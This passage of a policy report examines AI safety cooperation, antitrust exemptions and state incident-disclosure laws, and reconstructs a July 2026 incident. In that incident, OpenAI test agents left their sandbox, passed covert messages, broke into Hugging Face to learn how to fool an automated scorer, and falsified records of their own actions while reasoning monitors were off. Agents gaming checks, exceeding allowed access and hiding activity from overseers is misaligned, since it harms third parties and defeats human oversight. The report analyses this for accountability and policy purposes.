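The list leaves out many harms that affect people one at a time. Two companies that shared information about why their chatbots encouraged some users to hurt themselves would have to rely on existing law, which would probably protect them. Existing law would probably also protect most companies that share the warnings the bill covers.

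The second exemption would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI in order to reduce a listed risk. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction, but would not have to wait for approval. The bill sets no limit on how long a restriction could last. Its explicit ban on boycotts and dividing up markets applies only to the first exemption.

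If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove this, or if the department showed that their agreement would probably increase the overall risk. Customers could still sue over an agreement that did not qualify for the exemption, but they might not find out about it, because the bill would keep the companies' notices secret.

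The sponsors presented the bill mainly as protection for American companies. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office, describes it as a defence against Chinese espionage, and *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, puts distillation in its headline. Neither headline mentions coordinated delay, but that provision was already in an earlier version that Representative Bob Latta offered in the House (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

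Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported in September, citing one person familiar with the matter, that Congress's annual defence bill included the proposal. AIP's page on the separate bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after its introduction.

### Whether companies need an exemption

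Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support the bill because it would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. A company's lawyers may forbid a useful conversation that a court would have allowed, because they may be blamed for a lawsuit but get little credit for a warning that prevents an accident. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and even a successful defence may take years.

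Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether AI companies need a government waiver to work together on safety. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies did not have to wait for one. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said his company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety.

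In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said the proper answer to dangerous AI was regulation. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

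*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the companies' request "a ruse". An exemption could help the companies that are already ahead. Suppose the three leaders agree that nobody should release a model above a certain level of ability without a test that costs $50 million. They can all afford it, but a smaller company may not be able to, and the leaders can describe its exclusion as a safety measure.

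Guidance is probably enough for ordinary warnings. The legal risk is already low, and the government could reduce it further by answering requests for business review letters quickly, though such a letter does not prevent customers from suing. An agreement to delay development is harder to fit into existing law. If society wants companies to make such agreements, Congress should probably authorise them openly and require the companies to publish at least their existence and scope. The Banks–Schiff bill instead groups them with warnings about jailbreaks and keeps the notices secret.

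### Agreeing to slow development

Amodei's essay called on companies to cooperate to slow the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. On 18 September, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California.

The plaintiffs, who want to represent paying subscribers across the country, argue that the companies' public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also objects on safety grounds and warned against leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements". The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking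 Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, and four executives can praise the same idea in public without having made a deal. The lawsuit does not challenge the Forum's exchange of warnings, but it gives company lawyers a reason to be nervous about even public statements.

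The law can treat sharing safety information differently from agreeing to slow down, even when the result for customers is the same. Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI that a training method has made one of its models deceptive, and OpenAI then delays a model that used the same method. Customers wait longer, but OpenAI has made its own decision with better information. If the two companies instead promise each other to delay, each gives up its freedom to compete. Askell and colleagues make the related point that companies can cooperate on safety while continuing to compete on research.

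Voluntary sharing may not be enough if the danger comes from the race between companies. A company that receives a warning may still go ahead because it expects its rivals to do so. In that case, only an agreement or a law that binds all of them would help, and a law raises fewer antitrust problems than an agreement.

### The planned standards body

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set safety standards. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to a proposal by Hassabis, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government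 oversight. They had not announced a launch by early December.

The organization is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, it would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how companies report safety incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. The companies were still discussing whether it should test models itself, since a centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of this work.

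The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. According to 李, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

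Without that oversight, the new body would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. A federal agency supervises FINRA, brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and it can fine or expel them. Nobody has explained what the new body could do to a company that ignored its standards. Askell and colleagues suggest that the lack of a regulator's backing may also explain why Responsible Care, a safety programme run by American chemical companies, has been less successful than the nuclear industry's INPO.

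The body could still be useful if it made companies report incidents in the same way and certified auditors willing to criticise them. The Joint Commitment the companies signed five days after The Information's report calls for external auditors or evaluators, so somebody will have to decide who is qualified. But if the companies choose the body's leaders and fund it, a strict auditor may have trouble getting certified.

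The companies did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, but they might add them once those developers' models reached a certain level of ability. Some people in the industry worry that the standards will become a barrier to new competitors, especially developers of open models who have no part in writing them.

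## Laws that require AI companies to disclose

Since January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own. These laws are binding, whereas a company can leave a standards body or ignore a voluntary pledge.

### "Trust but verify"

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill, and asked three experts to advise on regulating advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The state would rely on the industry's expertise, but someone independent would check companies' safety claims.

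They argued for compulsory disclosure because AI companies had not settled on common norms and were still secretive about their training data, safety practices, testing and effects on the public. They did not think a company's own publications were enough, so they also wanted protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release. Existing regulators could then act on some of the dangers these reports revealed, even without a new AI agency.

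California's law, SB 53, relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they disclose. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030 and public risk assessments of models that companies use internally, with penalties of up to $10 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators dropped the audits, made the risk assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the bill. Two technology industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it.

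### What companies must publish in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. Most of the bill's duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

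A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The company can change its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

The developer must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, by the time it releases a new model. In the report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can therefore no longer release a covered model and publish its safety results three weeks later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

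The law sets no standard for how good any of this has to be. A company could comply with the part on outside evaluators by writing that it never uses them. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Companies may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. These requirements are stricter than those for fracking chemicals in many states, where drillers hardly have to justify their secrecy claims. But no official routinely reviews the redactions, whereas EPA has to review many secrecy claims about industrial chemicals.

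The redaction rule lets companies withhold information to protect trade secrets, but not to protect their reputations. A company could probably withhold the details of a new training method, but it would find it harder to justify withholding the fact that its model had failed a safety test.

### What only the state sees

Large developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of models they use internally. They send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot see these summaries, and within the agency only staff who need the information may read them.

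Developers of every size must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

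The threshold for catastrophic risk is the same here as in the law's whistleblower rules (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an AI system that evades human control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the system carries out without meaningful human oversight.

These definitions leave out most near misses. A developer would probably not have to report that a foreign government had stolen a model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt, or that an AI agent had stolen $900 million if the agent injured nobody and did not deceive the company. By comparison, the maker of a self-driving car has to report a minor crash if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. An earlier version of the bill defined some kinds of incident more broadly, but legislators limited them to cases of actual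 harm.

Only the fourth kind of incident can be a near miss, and the company has to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher risk. DuPont made a similar judgement about whether its findings showed a "substantial risk", and did not report them to EPA for years. Whether OpenAI should have reported its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also depends on how one reads these definitions.

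A developer must report an incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state can be short, but it must give the date, describe the incident plainly, explain why it qualifies and say whether it involved internal use of the model.

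Californians cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law. The legislature reasoned that publication could endanger the public or interfere with the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep a report secret until a weakness is fixed, but the exemption has no time limit. It may also be hard to undo, because under *Monsanto* the state might have to pay companies for any trade secrets it revealed by publishing old reports.

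From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents without naming the companies. Because so few companies train models of this size, even a brief description could identify the one involved, and the office may have to choose between anonymity and useful detail.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois enacted its own law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Both states copied most of California's definitions, often word for word.

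| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Trigger for a report | Critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California | Serious incident, which can be a single death |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
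| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European Commission's AI Office |
| Public access to reports | None, but a yearly anonymous summary from 2027 | None, but a yearly anonymous summary from 2028 | None, but a yearly anonymous summary by 2029 | No duty to publish them |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

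New York's deadline is stricter than California's because it is shorter and because it begins once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company cannot gain time by prolonging its investigation. In all three states, a company can correct its report later. Cruise's staff knew within seven hours that their car had dragged a pedestrian, so 72 hours should be enough for the basic facts of most incidents.

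The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to register with the state, name their main owners and pay for the new office. That office can add reporting and publication rules, so New York could ask for more information without passing another law. Unlike the California and Illinois laws, the act does not include whistleblower protections.

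Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

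This is much closer to "trust but verify" than California's law, but it has two weaknesses. First, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's section on frameworks and publication. Incident reporting is in another section, so the auditor has no direct duty to look for incidents the company failed to report, although a good auditor might find some while checking whether the company followed its own incident procedures. Second, the company may redact the copy it gives to state officials as well as the public one.

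The penalties in the three states are small for companies of this size. A developer that barely qualifies as large earns $1 million in less than 18 hours. In California and New York, the main penalties apply only to large developers, even though smaller frontier developers must also report incidents. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, as in California, so an injured person could not sue a company for failing to report.

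European law covers more models and more kinds of harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU has a lower computing threshold, can designate smaller models individually, and counts large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental damage among the risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for certain harms to health or property. A company that does not sign the code must show its compliance with the Act in another way.

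The EU's AI Act does not require outside evaluation, but the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself since August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3% of turnover, which would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

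However, European residents may not learn much more than Californians. Developers send their detailed reports to the AI Office and, under the code, publish at most summaries of their frameworks and model reports.

### Federal proposals

In early December 2026, the United States had no federal law requiring AI companies to disclose safety information. An executive order in June set up a voluntary programme in which companies can let the government examine models before release. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

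The proposals are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice an unreported incident. A state official who receives a short summary every three months is unlikely to notice one.

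None of the three would override stronger state laws. The Trump administration wants a light federal law that would override them. In December 2025, the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The first prominent dispute over compliance with SB 53 concerned public documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that the law requires. The company wrote that it would rate each new model from tier one to tier three on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Higher tiers would call for stronger safeguards.

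In September the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. The system cards for these models did not give a tier for any of the four risks.

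OpenAI answered that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. Under the older framework, it had rated Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks "critical", the highest level, so it had disclosed at least one alarming result.

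This defence is reasonable for cyberattacks, where the two frameworks overlap, but weak for loss of control, which, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not cover. If OpenAI never assigned a tier for that risk, it appears to have broken a promise that the law makes binding. If it assigned one privately, it apparently left the result out of the published summary. OpenAI could still argue that it had promised in its framework only to assess the risk, not to publish the tier, but the law separately requires companies to summarise their results.

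Only California's attorney general can take the matter to court. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million. If a court counted each missing tier for each release separately, there would be 12 violations and the maximum would be $12 million.

A small outside group could make this accusation because both the framework and the system cards were public. It could not have checked in the same way whether OpenAI had reported every critical safety incident. But the case may also encourage companies to make vaguer promises. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the law lets companies choose their own rules and then requires them to follow those rules. A company that had promised only to "consider" loss of control would have been much harder to accuse. New York's law requires frameworks to describe the company's methods "in detail", which may discourage vagueness,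 though officials will have to decide how much detail is enough.

### Securities filings

Companies that sell shares to the American public must also describe the main risks to their business in their annual reports, and they may not mislead investors about anything material, meaning anything a reasonable investor would consider important. They must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

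Securities disclosure rules can cover events that SB 53 leaves out. If thieves stole the weights of a listed company's best model and nobody was hurt, California might not require a report. But the theft could destroy much of the model's commercial value, so the company would probably have to tell its investors. The filing would be public, and investors who lost money because the company had misled them could sue.

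This route is limited because it protects shareholders rather than the public. A danger to the public is material only if it could also cost the company a significant amount, through lawsuits, lost sales or new regulation. A model that injured a few people might have very little effect on the accounts of a company worth $2 trillion. A developer that has not offered shares to the public usually files nothing.

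Companies can also satisfy the duty to describe risks with general warnings that AI "may" cause harm. Readers learn little from such a warning about whether harm has already happened, and it can mislead them if it has. Saeri and colleagues found that many large companies do not acknowledge AI risk at all. A specific rule can make financial reports more useful. Mine owners reduced injuries after they had to list their safety violations in these reports, and a similar rule could require AI companies to list actual incidents instead of possible harms.

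### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Opponents of state AI laws argue that the laws cost too much. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that many state proposals, including ones in California and New York, impose costs on the rest of the country that far outweigh their local benefits. Both write for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Cost is a weak objection to most of what SB 53 requires, because the leading developers were already publishing frameworks and system cards, and smaller frontier developers have far fewer duties. It may be a stronger objection to the annual audits in Illinois.

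A second complaint is that companies will face a patchwork of state rules. Thierer told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country and that companies would in practice have to follow the strictest state's rules. So far the three frontier laws differ little. A company could meet all their ordinary incident deadlines by sending the same facts to each state's authorities within 72 hours, and each law provides for accepting an equivalent federal reporting system. Thierer is right that the strictest state can set the standard for everyone. Once Illinois requires a published audit, people in every other state can read it too, which is a problem only if the audits turn out to be useless or very expensive.

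The most serious objection is that companies will produce more documents without making anyone safer. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, listed the RAISE Act among the worst state AI laws and complained of "mountains of paperwork" and unclear reporting requirements. A company can comply with these laws by writing a poor framework and following it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, another think tank that generally favours free markets, nevertheless argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Without such laws, a company could also drop a safety promise and not explain why.

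Disclosures are useful only if somebody uses them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but waiting for proof may allow people to be harmed first. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that improve themselves without human help. The state also has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be and which incident reports to examine first.

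This advice comes from people who helped design the approach. The lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, and one contributor now works at the office that receives the incident reports. But they do not present SB 53 as sufficient, and their recommendation on incidents addresses its biggest gap. If the state's first yearly summary lists no incidents, readers will not know whether there were no serious incidents, companies failed to report them, or the law defined them too narrowly. California could reduce that uncertainty by inviting confidential reports of near misses, as NASA does for pilots, and publishing them without names.

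## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: who was told what, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. A California official later said that state law had not required OpenAI to report the incident. The public learned about it because both companies published accounts. A team at OpenAI had seen warning signs about eight weeks before the company's first announcement.

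### From the first signs to the public announcement

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team at OpenAI | An agent was using an improvised message board to reach other agents, and agents had gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | Agents in a hacking test were using an internal software service as a message board. The responders advised that the test could continue |
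| 5 July | The leaders of OpenAI's incident response | Agents had taken control of that service and overloaded it. The leaders did not grasp that agents were communicating, or why it mattered |
| 6 July | JFrog, which makes the service's software | A flaw that the agents had exploited |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | An intruder was in its systems, and it cut off the intruder's access |
| 16 July | The public | AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which did not know whose model they used |
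| 17 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI, as a customer, wanted to know whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | An alert revealed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | Both companies | OpenAI's agents were probably the intruder |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 5 August | A security conference in Las Vegas | The agents had been leaving each other messages since May |
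| 26 August | The public | Full reports by OpenAI and by outside investigators |

OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident about a day after it connected its agents to the intrusion. Most of the delay came before that, when different employees each knew part of what had happened. Cruise, by comparison, left the worst facts it knew out of its first reports.

The responders on 27 June had the best chance to stop the agents, because they recognised the message board and knew which test it came from. They may have thought the activity was normal for a hacking test. Eight days later, the leaders of the next response treated the outage mainly as a software flaw. Their staff fixed the flaw, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had built a new message board. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signs should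 have led to an earlier response.

Companies failed to pass warnings to other companies before the crash of flight 514 and the accident at Three Mile Island, but at OpenAI the failure was between teams in the same company. No reporting law or industry agreement would have fixed that directly. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern and who can stop a test. After the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

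Hugging Face published its first notice three days after it cut off the intruder. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) outlined the intrusion, advised customers to replace their access tokens and said the company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. Hugging Face had also notified law enforcement. As a lesson for other companies, the notice reported that commercial AI models had refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use an open model on its own computers instead.

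The notice is a good example of giving the basic facts first and the explanation later, but it contained no server addresses or account names that OpenAI could have compared with its own records. The companies discovered the connection almost by accident on 20 July, when OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials that its agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the intrusion, and had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

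Publishing such details can help attackers hide what they did. Sharing them privately would have been safer, but Hugging Face was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum.

### Where the accounts conflict

Some of the disagreements are minor. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, based on a video of the conference talk, while OpenAI's report gives 17 July.

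It matters more whether OpenAI knew about the agents' messages when it restarted the tests. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reported after the talk that OpenAI had discovered the messages in early July and stopped the agents from posting more. *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) also reported that the company had cleared the message board. Three weeks later, OpenAI said that rebuilding the service had cleared the board as a side effect.

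OpenAI may have cleared the board deliberately, in which case it restarted the tests knowing that its agents had been communicating, or by accident, in which case the people in charge did not understand what they had deleted. The June alert fits either account, since the on-call responders could have known something their leaders did not. Only OpenAI's internal records could show which happened.

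OpenAI's first announcement also gave a flattering impression of how it had found out about the intrusion. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". It also credited Hugging Face with stopping the intrusion on Hugging Face's systems, but a reader could easily have thought that OpenAI had detected the intrusion while it was happening. According to the August report, the alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Nobody at OpenAI connected the alert to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July.

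The announcement also called one of the two models involved a "pre-release model". A week later OpenAI added that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

### What Hugging Face and OpenAI each revealed

Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction of the incident at the end of July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates it to 27 July, while *Fortune* dates it to 29 July. The earlier date is more likely, because OpenAI linked to the reconstruction in an update on 28 July.

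According to the reconstruction's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, and the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the hacking test. In Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a cloud command that could have destroyed something, it asked only for a simulation.

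Dubach warns against reading too much into such findings, because a company can truthfully say that it released no tampered software even if an intruder was able to tamper with it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that its published software was clean. OpenAI later reported that its agents had downloaded four private code repositories and modified one, although the change never reached a released product. Both statements can be true, but a customer who read only the first might have underestimated how far the agents got.

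Hugging Face could describe what the agents did to its systems but had to infer why. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning and its own records of earlier events. Its 37-page report revealed the signs in May and June. The report also revealed that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure by 19 July. OpenAI admitted that it had not used its automated monitors of models' reasoning on these tests. It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the calculation itself, after improving its ability to detect this kind of behaviour.

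### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI also invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. Two of them worked for METR, the independent evaluator, and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

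OpenAI chose the official period, which ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigators agreed not to examine the agents' behaviour in May, the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's systems, or how well the company's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. They therefore could not check who at OpenAI had known about the message board, or when, and the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of this.

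Within those limits, access improved as the work went on. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in two draft reports, and each time the company invited them back. For the last visit it provided a much broader set. To check that this set was nearly complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

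This check is worth copying because a company that selects the evidence can make an investigation misleading without altering any documents. Illinois's new auditors will face the same problem when they visit AI developers.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had more than 100. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the published report whether the removals mattered, and they wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers who trusted the investigators could therefore tell whether the removals had distorted the report without seeing what was removed.

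The investigators accepted no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They admitted that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

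They also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyse the transcripts. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

Even so, the investigation corrected the usual explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had announced in July that the agents did it to steal the test's solutions, and Hugging Face had inferred the same. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers. But the agents suspected that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers and fail them for cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The scorer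 did not make that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

The correction changes the practical lesson. If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have made a similar attack less likely by keeping the answers off other companies' servers. Agents that try to make cheating look honest are a more general problem. Some of the agents in this incident tampered with the records of their own actions, and at least 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsifications, which the investigators took to be tests of the technique.

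OpenAI's publications that day were inconsistent about the motive for the attack. In its technical report, the company still described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. In its shorter post, it explained that many agents already had the answers and were worried about the scorer. Someone who read only the technical report would probably have missed the correction.

### What critics still wanted to know

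Technology executives began asking for more detail within days of the first announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a round table on 23 July, saying that the company was still investigating. The next day, OpenAI promised a technical report but didn't say when it would publish it. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the agents' logs with sensitive details removed.

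OpenAI finally explained the background in a conference talk. Forlini pointed out that companies usually describe security incidents in a blog post or written report. The talk was useful, and anybody could watch the video a day later, but a talk is harder to check and quote than a document.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's written report less technical than Hugging Face's. OpenAI left out the instructions it gave the agents, the code they used and the actual messages that its staff had shown at the conference. Wijk and colleagues filled some of these gaps by publishing examples of the messages and describing the instructions. OpenAI had told each agent to use only one specified weakness in the target software, which makes it harder to blame the attack on a badly worded prompt.

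The largest gap concerns training. OpenAI disclosed that some forms of cheating and unauthorised communication became more common or more serious while it trained the main model, but outsiders have not been able to investigate why. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for earlier incidents, and suggests that the most thorough investigations also remove parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes. OpenAI could give investigators confidential access to the training data, as it did with the transcripts.

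### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August, California legislators held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told them the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

Most of the law's definitions clearly did not apply, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the category for models that deceive their developers might have covered the attack.

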